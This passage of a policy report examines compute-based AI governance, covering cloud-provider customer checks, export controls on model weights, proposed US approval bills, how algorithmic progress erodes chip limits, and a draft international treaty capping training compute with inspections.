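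Providers may also be able to tell training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if undeclared training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. The provider could dismiss many of these by looking at the customer or the size of the job. A worse problem is that researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

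Even a compute provider that monitored its customers closely could not tell what data a developer had used or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Heim, Fist and colleagues say that this would currently require access to the customer's code and data. They hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else. Until then, providers can report who trained a large model and how much compute it took, but someone else has to find out whether the model is safe.

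The arrangement is weakest where the cloud provider is also the AI developer. Google, for example, would be reporting on itself, and other providers have close commercial ties to the developers they serve. Heim, Fist and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own chips, but this loses the main advantage of an intermediary, that it has less reason to lie than the developer does. Regulators would need their own inspectors for these companies.

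Know-your-customer checks are harder for inference than for training. A large training run involves one identifiable customer and a contract worth millions. Inference involves enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs, and checking each one would reveal much more about what ordinary people do.

Few of these proposals are law in the United States. Executive Order 14110 directed the government to make providers identify foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models, but President Trump revoked the order before officials finished the rule. The main customer checks today come from export controls. The November 2026 rule on rented chips makes data centres investigate who owns their customers, and companies in China that buy H200s under the January 2026 policy have to check who uses the chips remotely. Both rules concern customers' nationality, so a reckless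 American developer would pass the checks. The European, Californian and New York duties described above apply to developers, not to the companies that rent them chips. Supervising training runs for safety and cutting off developers who break safety rules remain proposals.

### Using export controls on models

The US government has also tried to apply export controls to models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, much as it would for an advanced chip. The two controls supported each other, because denying a country the chips to train a model achieves little if someone can send it the finished model.

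BIS stopped enforcing the category, along with the rest of the rule, in May 2025. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed it in the same November 2026 document that restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. A data centre may therefore need a licence to let a Chinese company use 800 H100s, while the export-control list no longer has a category for the weights of a model trained on 100,000 of them. The loss may not matter much for now, because the control never covered models whose weights were already public, and American companies have a strong commercial reason to keep their best weights secret.

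On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The government had not run a formal testing process or set a standard for when a model was too dangerous to release.

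The legal basis was doubtful. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if it never leaves the country. But a chatbot's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that BIS has said potential access to something that does not yet exist is not a release. The department might have had a stronger legal case if it had used the category for model weights, but it had already abandoned that control.

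The episode shows that a government can stop a known laboratory from offering a model without restricting its chips. The order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights, and it would have achieved little against a model that people had already downloaded. The episode also shows that without agreed tests, a government can use this power badly and developers can't know what standard to prepare for. Transformer criticised the decision as arbitrary, and noted that the government's poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

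An executive order from the same month was meant to be gentler. It states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. But it also sets up a government benchmark to measure when a model's capabilities have become dangerous, whereas President Biden's order relied on compute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" that the administration reportedly completed in August but did not publish. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare also called the result a licensing system in practice. Whether or not that is fair, a company that has seen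 what happened to Anthropic is unlikely to regard such a request as optional.

### Bills that would require approval

Two bills would give approval a proper legal basis. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Neither is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

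MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. SAFE would therefore cover the dangerous period before release that MONITOR's approval requirement seems to leave out. Private organisations may find it easier to hire experts and expand quickly, but they might also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, though June's events suggest they would need some protection from political pressure.

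Under both bills, whether a model is allowed depends mainly on what it can do. SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, make companies set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute is one of the main inputs, so CAISI could presumably limit it. Hashim and colleagues do not say how either bill defines advanced models, or whether the definition includes a compute threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used a combination of compute, revenue and spending thresholds and let an official raise each one, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* used only a compute threshold, set at 10^26 operations.

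Under SAFE, a company could break a limit on capabilities before anyone knew, because a developer only learns how capable a model is by training and testing it. A limit on compute could apply before training began. If frontier training compute would normally grow fivefold in a year, CAISI might allow it only to double, and Grok 4's successor would then be limited to 10^27 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^27. To enforce this limit on models, CAISI would need reliable records of who was using large clusters, which the cloud providers' reports and the proposed chip registry could help provide. But a company could obey the limit and still make faster progress than CAISI intended by finding better methods.

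SAFE also has the broadest political support of the three, though this means only that it has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its biggest weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 11 times as large by then. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, mentions a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once.

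## How quickly do better algorithms weaken limits on hardware?

A limit on computing power weakens every year even if nobody breaks it, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of this algorithmic progress range from about a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction in the training compute needed each year. A capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today, about twice the largest known training run, would be achievable with 16 H100s almost eight years from now at the slow end of that range and about two years from now at the fast end.

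### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Suppose the least compute used to train a model to a given test score was 10^24 FLOP in 2024 and 10^23 FLOP in 2025. Algorithmic progress over that year was then tenfold. To estimate the rate well, a researcher needs the release dates and training compute of many models, and their scores on the same test. But developers often keep their training compute secret, and few tests stay useful for long because models soon get nearly everything right.

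In an early study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why such results depend on the score that models are required to reach. Better methods seem to have saved little compute if an early model could reach the score with slightly more, but a great deal if the score is so hard that the early model might have needed an almost unlimited amount.

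The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their formula adapts the 2022 scaling law, without its constant for unavoidable error:

**L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β**

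As before, L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text. Time in years is t, while a and b measure how fast better methods increase the value of each weight and each piece of text. If a and b were zero, newer models would be better only because they had more weights or more training text. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes a + b about 0.99, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^0.99, or 2.7, each year. Most later work rounds this to 3.

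The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, called the objection potentially devastating in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI.

### Why newer estimates are higher

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025. Scher matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher found every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and drew the best-fitting line through them.

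The compute needed fell about twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold a year at another. The median yearly reduction was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

A simpler check is to compare two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That rate is equivalent to a saving of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to run because it wrote far more text before answering.

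One critic suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks. The critic declined a bet Scher offered but predicted about a 13-fold fall over the following year. Scher and the critic therefore both thought 3 was too low for this kind of progress.

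Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. Their main estimate was sixfold a year, but they worked out how capability rises with compute from only 12 Llama models. A method much like Scher's gave about tenfold, but they considered it unreliable.

| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
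| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, with updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Epoch Capabilities Index | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgement) | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly inference compute | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

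Other sources give figures towards the lower end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the figure at 3 or 4. But those three don't measure the same thing. One is the 2024 study of text prediction, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one is a calculation from the falling price of running models.

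Much of the disagreement is about what to include. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's benchmarks also capture gains from post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Scher included models that had learned from stronger ones, while Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude them.

Some of this progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues, mainly from experience, that much of it does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in models and data since 2019, and they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas open collections now draw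 on the whole internet and use trained classifiers to select useful pages. If the data is public, the source of the gain makes little difference to chip restrictions, because a developer with a small cluster can download it too.

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, from frontier progress, which lets the leaders do more with the compute they have. Catch-up is probably faster, because followers know the capability is achievable and can learn from the leader's model. It is also the better guide to how quickly a limit on small clusters weakens, if someone else has already built the stronger model.

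### Gains that appear only at large scale

If the 2024 estimate held from 2014 to 2023, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not observe a gain that large in their data, and they warned that they had no convincing evidence that modern methods could make a very small model match a much larger one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated where the gains came from. The researchers trained small language models with and without particular inventions, such as better optimisers and new ways of encoding word order. Most of these inventions reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together with the change to a newer network design, they reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the individual reductions would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for untested inventions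 included, the total reduction at small scale was under 100-fold.

The team then compared two network designs at a range of sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one fragment at a time. The transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017, underlies nearly all current language models. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their benchmark for 2023, and estimated the total gain:

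**352 (transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of weights and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400**

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both become more valuable as training runs grow. The seemingly steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come mostly from two inventions and much more compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms may have been only 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years.

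If this pattern continues, chip restrictions would also slow algorithmic progress. A developer with few chips would get less from each new method and might miss some methods because they look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues name regulatory restrictions among the limits that could have this effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in research would not help a developer until it had more chips.

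The evidence for this is thin. As Ho points out in the Epoch AI review, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the estimates for large training runs extrapolate far beyond the tested range. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data is a more plausible explanation for this than scale. The study covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out most work on reasoning.

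Even a small cluster of sixteen H100s can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, some 15 times the amount that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023. That is enough to get most of the transformer's advantage. Scale dependence would therefore keep a chip limit effective only if the next important inventions need much larger runs. A lasting limit would also give researchers a reason to look for methods that help only small runs, which they have had little reason to do so far.

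### How long until a small cluster is enough?

A simple formula turns these rates into time. Let C be the compute a capability needs today, c the compute a small cluster can supply, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. After t years the capability needs C ÷ g^t, and the cluster can supply it when that figure has fallen to c:

**t = ln(C/c) / ln(g)**

Suppose the law leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unsupervised. At 40% utilisation for a year, 16 H100s supply c = 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose also that a dangerous capability takes C = 10^27 FLOP today, though nobody knows the true figure. C is then 5,000 times c. The table gives the number of years until a year-long run on each cluster would be enough to produce the capability.

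| Yearly gain | 160 H100s | 16 H100s | 1 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more than the size of the cluster. If a government cut the limit from 160 chips to 16, it would gain two years at the slowest rate but only seven months at the fastest. Barnett expects governance based on compute to become infeasible eventually if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers this erosion almost impossible to reverse.

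The formula assumes that g is the same for large and small runs. If new methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year at the frontier but only threefold on a small cluster, the relevant time is much closer to 7.8 years than to 3.7. The formula also assumes that g stays constant. If AI systems took over much of the research and raised g from 3 to 10 after two years, the 16 chips would be enough after 4.7 years instead of 7.8.

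*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulated whether such research could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It did in 49% of the simulations, but the result depended heavily on the starting rate of efficiency gains. Research kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest starting gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. This starting rate is therefore the main unknown in forecasts of runaway progress, and it is also the number regulators most need to set a chip limit.

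### Cheaper chips and distillation

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. A limit that counts only chips weakens as owners replace old chips with faster ones. If chips improve 1.5-fold and methods threefold each year, the combined gain is 4.5-fold a year, and the time in the example falls from 7.8 years to 5.7. A limit set in H100-equivalents largely avoids this problem, though cheaper hardware would still let more people afford a cluster of the permitted size.

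Distillation can produce much larger savings, but only once. DistilBERT, an early example in the Epoch AI review, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train, excluding the compute used to train BERT itself. Microsoft later trained its Phi models in a similar way, on text generated by stronger models, and distillation probably helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

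Estimates of algorithmic progress that include distilled models therefore don't show how fast a developer could advance alone. They also don't show how fast small clusters would catch up under a worldwide limit on training, which would leave no new, stronger models to copy. Developers can themselves limit copying by controlling who uses their models. Scher mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

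### Longer inference

Frontier developers now train their models to reason at length before they answer. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that a model without this training would have needed about ten times the training compute to match the earliest reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

In the formula, a single tenfold gain of this kind shortens the time by 2.1 years at g = 3 and by one year at g = 10. Adding this gain to Scher's estimate would count it twice, because Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort.

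Each tenfold increase in the length of a model's reasoning tends to add about the same number of points to its score, so large improvements quickly come to require a lot of compute. A small cluster that uses 100 times as much compute on each answer can give only a hundredth as many answers. That is a serious handicap for a company with millions of customers, but less so for someone who needs one answer. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The same critic replied that the cost of inference does matter for work at the edge of what models can do.

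Barnett notes that if a dangerous result took an enormous amount of inference, only large clusters could produce it, and supervisors would already be watching them. Longer inference therefore weakens a limit on training alone more than one that also covers large inference clusters. Ansari adds that software which gives a model tools and memory can also raise its capabilities after training, and that compression lets some capable models run on consumer hardware. A record of training compute would not include the effects of either.

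### Training across distant sites

Researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication between chips, so that sites far apart can train one model together. Barnett cites recent work by frontier companies and smaller groups. One of these smaller groups trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet in 2026. At the ratio of text to weights in the earlier scaling table, training a model of that size would take about 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount in the example.

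Distributed training doesn't reduce the total compute a model needs. To perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, a developer would need 5,000 clusters of 16 H100s, or 80,000 chips, even if spreading them out caused no loss of efficiency. A project on that scale would be hard to hide from a government that tracked chip sales. But if algorithms improved tenfold each year, after two years the same capability would take only 50 such clusters. Distributed training therefore threatens a chip limit much more when combined with better algorithms than it does by itself.

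Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unsupervised clusters or lowering the limit on their size. Internet providers and intelligence agencies could also look for signs of such projects. A lower size limit would bring many more harmless owners under supervision, so maintaining the same level of safety becomes more intrusive with each improvement in these methods.

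### Delay and denial

Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. If everyone gets the same methods, a developer that can perform 10^27 FLOP stays 5,000 times ahead of one limited to 2 × 10^23, however efficient both become. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that lead equals about 55 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly four times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the larger developer also gains more from each new method.

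The delay can grow. If the leader's training runs keep growing fivefold a year while the small cluster stays the same, in two years the leader will use 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in one run. With a tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the small cluster would need 5.1 years to match the model from that run, compared with 3.7 years for the leader's model today. Controls can therefore keep a rival behind for as long as they remain in place, although they can't permanently deny it any particular capability.

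That is enough if the aim is to stay ahead, but not if the danger depends on an absolute level of capability. A model that can help someone make a pandemic virus remains just as dangerous after the leader has built a better model. The leader's model may help with defence, but mainly where defenders can act as quickly as attackers. Where they can't, the value of the delay depends on how people use the extra time.

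A country might need five years to prepare for such a model, for example to build vaccine factories and improve the air filters in public buildings. The same formula gives the largest cluster it could leave unsupervised during that time, which is about 330 H100s if algorithms improve threefold a year and less than one if they improve tenfold. At 60-fold, a single H100 could train the model in under an hour by the end of the fifth year, so no practical limit on chips would be strict enough. These figures assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for very small training runs, which the work on scale gives some reason to doubt.

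A government could lower its limits as algorithms improve, but it would have to guess how fast. Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year implies a total gain of 8-fold to 125,000-fold over three years. Officials could narrow this range by regularly testing the best models trained on small clusters. Restrictions on research could slow these improvements, though they would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips.

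The technology for stricter supervision may also arrive too late. Ansari cites a timeline in which on-chip mechanisms take between five and a half and eight years to become widespread. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, these mechanisms might be in place before 16 H100s could train the model in the example. If they became ten times as efficient each year, 16 H100s would be able to train it almost two years before the mechanisms were widespread, even if chip companies met the shortest schedule.

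## Could advanced AI computing be capped worldwide?

Better algorithms weaken any limit on chips, so the strictest proposal for a worldwide cap would also restrict AI research. Scher and colleagues present it as a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers could do so safely, which might take decades. The proposal is based on the view that superintelligence built with today's methods could cause human extinction, and that AI companies are not on track to prevent this.

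Some proponents want a worldwide cap because a country that paused alone would soon lose its lead. In 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, and the gap now looks smaller. They accept that governments are not yet worried enough to sign an agreement.

### What the draft treaty would limit

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
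| Training a model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a registered, monitored facility |

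The ceiling on training compute is about a five-hundredth of the estimated amount used for Grok 4. Even training DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because methods may improve before a treaty takes effect. The coalition could exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. People could also keep using existing models, 50 to 100 of which had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download, so the treaty limits further training instead of recalling them.

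The limit of 16 H100s would have cost about $500,000 to reach in 2025, which is more than a hobbyist would spend but little for a company. It is about a fiftieth of the 760 H100s that one data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a US licence. Four Rubin GPUs match 16 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic, but the draft also defines the limit by total processing performance (TPP), which two Rubins would exceed. Negotiators would have to choose one definition. A separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster is meant to stop people from training a large model across many small clusters.

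Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because of how long a prohibited run would take on them. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but take two years to reach 10^24. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, reaching 10^24 would take about five years.

Companies could keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site, approve any later move and witness the destruction of broken chips. The coalition could also limit global production of AI chips each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the coalition.

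### How one state could check another's chips

The United States and China would each need evidence that the other had declared all its large clusters and was not using them for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues rate the methods for finding clusters of different sizes. The times in the table assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Methods rated very useful for finding it in another country |
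|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellites, electricity monitoring, chip sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

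Large computing sites need heavy transmission lines, which satellites can see. Some factories, such as aluminium smelters, need them too, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check for hidden computers. For smaller clusters, inspectors would compare what owners declared with what manufacturers and distributors had sold. Smuggled chips would be missing from those records, and Scher and colleagues think China may already have between 100,000 and 1 million smuggled chips.

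The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. According to its appendix, however, governments are expected to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but to take two years to register the rest.

A hidden cluster is a serious threat only if it can produce something more dangerous than the models people already have. At 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, 10,000 hidden H100s would need nearly four years to match the compute used for Grok 4, and 1,000 would need nearly 40 years. Satellites have a good chance of finding the larger site, and the smaller one is too slow to matter unless someone finds more efficient training methods. The treaty therefore depends heavily on its limits on research. If secret research made training ten times as efficient each year, after two years the 1,000 chips could train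 a model equivalent to Grok 4 in under five months.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so inspectors could have a data centre fitted with slow cables, which would let it run existing models but not train large new ones. They could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. Chips that reported their own use would make this less intrusive, but that technology is not ready. Until it is, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in data centres permanently and switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

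### Could anyone enforce limits on research?

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips and on training across distant sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Without these limits, a training run at the 10^24 ceiling could match Grok 4 after 5.7 years if methods became three times as efficient each year, or after 2.7 years if they became ten times as efficient each year.

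*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance or discourage cheating. They include interviews with researchers, auditors who work inside AI companies, and software that searches a company's code for new training methods. Whistleblowers might receive money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

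Small secret projects are the hardest to catch. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the inventions behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the treaty's cluster limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers would still need more chips to test whether an idea worked in a large model, and those tests would be easier to detect.

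Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to progress, so governments would have fairly few people to watch. But AI systems may soon do much of the research. Governments can interview researchers and notice when one disappears into a secret project, whereas a copy of a model running on a few chips leaves far fewer traces.

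Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, even the 10% figure would stretch the 2.7 years above to 27, so the ban could be useful even if many people broke it. But the estimate has little evidence behind it, and progress sometimes comes in large jumps. One study that Scher and colleagues cite found that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for training about sevenfold. A secret group that made a similar discovery could undo years of restraint without warning.

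### Military sites and the nuclear precedent

Governments will not want to open military data centres to foreign inspectors, so the draft would allow more automated checks there and limit how much of the site inspectors could see. A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours.

Challenge inspections need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. The draft treaty relies instead on each side's intelligence agencies, which would at least learn from a veto where to look.

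Barnett, who helped write the draft, answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. Their agreement shows that rivals can accept inspections when they fear the alternative enough. But START I let each side keep 6,000 deployed warheads, so a few hidden missiles would barely have changed the balance of power, whereas one hidden data centre might change it completely under an AI treaty.

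The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that inspectors can monitor an industry for decades. It watches more than 700 nuclear facilities, using equipment that includes over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them despite sanctions. Four failures in half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would not be good enough for AI by the standard of Scher and colleagues, who consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

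### States that refuse or cheat

A country that refused to join would lose access to new AI chips and the machines for making them. It could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the coalition forbade that too. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force could contain a few such countries, but not if they already had large numbers of untracked chips. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first.

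If sanctions failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. These threats are believable against a small state with one large data centre, but much less so against a country with nuclear weapons. Countries outside the treaty would also not be bound by the promise not to retaliate. To make it harder for the United States or China to leave, Scher and colleagues suggest that each could install switches in the other's data centres, or that both could put their chips in third countries.

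A government's temptation to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. In the earlier example of two racing countries, leading the world was worth 1 to a government, a world led by its rival 0.5 and a shared outcome 0.75. Suppose a government thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, a figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept. If it cheats and wins, its expected value is 0.90, more than the 0.75 from obeying the treaty. If the rival finds out in time and wins the race instead, the cheater's expected value is only 0.45. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time is above one in three.

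On these numbers, inspections do not have to be perfect. But Scher and colleagues are too quick to assume that a 10% risk of extinction would persuade every government to stop. In this example, a government that was sure it could cheat undetected would obey only if it put the risk above 25%. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would see that racing makes everyone worse off. That is plausible for a government worried enough to propose the treaty, but less so for one that signed under pressure.

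### Which options could governments lose by waiting?

Barnett asks which developments would make such a treaty harder or impossible later. The table gives his ratings of 15 of them.

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips | Algorithms keep improving |
| AI companies gain political influence | Governments cannot track new chip production | New kinds of AI need much less compute, or longer inference adds dangerous abilities |
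| States refuse inspections | Distributed training becomes practical | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| States will not punish violations | Limits on research fail | Somebody releases such a model |
| | Society comes to depend on AI | Somebody releases a model that can run and spread by itself |
| | Power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

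The most obvious objection to the treaty is that governments would refuse inspections. Barnett considers this refusal reversible, since governments can change their minds after a frightening incident, but by then they might be unable to find the chips or undo the progress in algorithms. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't establish a deadline, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement.

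One of the treaty's assumptions may no longer hold. The treaty lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought none could clearly speed up AI research substantially. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, though this is probably an overestimate. If today's models can substantially help to develop more dangerous ones, Barnett would count them as catastrophically dangerous, and inspectors would have to monitor inference too. The limit of 16 H100s would then be too high, since a cluster of that size can run many frontier models.

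### Milder agreements

A chip registry would not stop anyone from using chips, so governments could accept it much more easily than a cap. Governments cannot easily reconstruct ownership records later, so a registry is valuable even if nobody uses it to enforce a cap. Barnett would also discourage direct chip sales to small buyers and have them rent from large data centres, which are easier to monitor.

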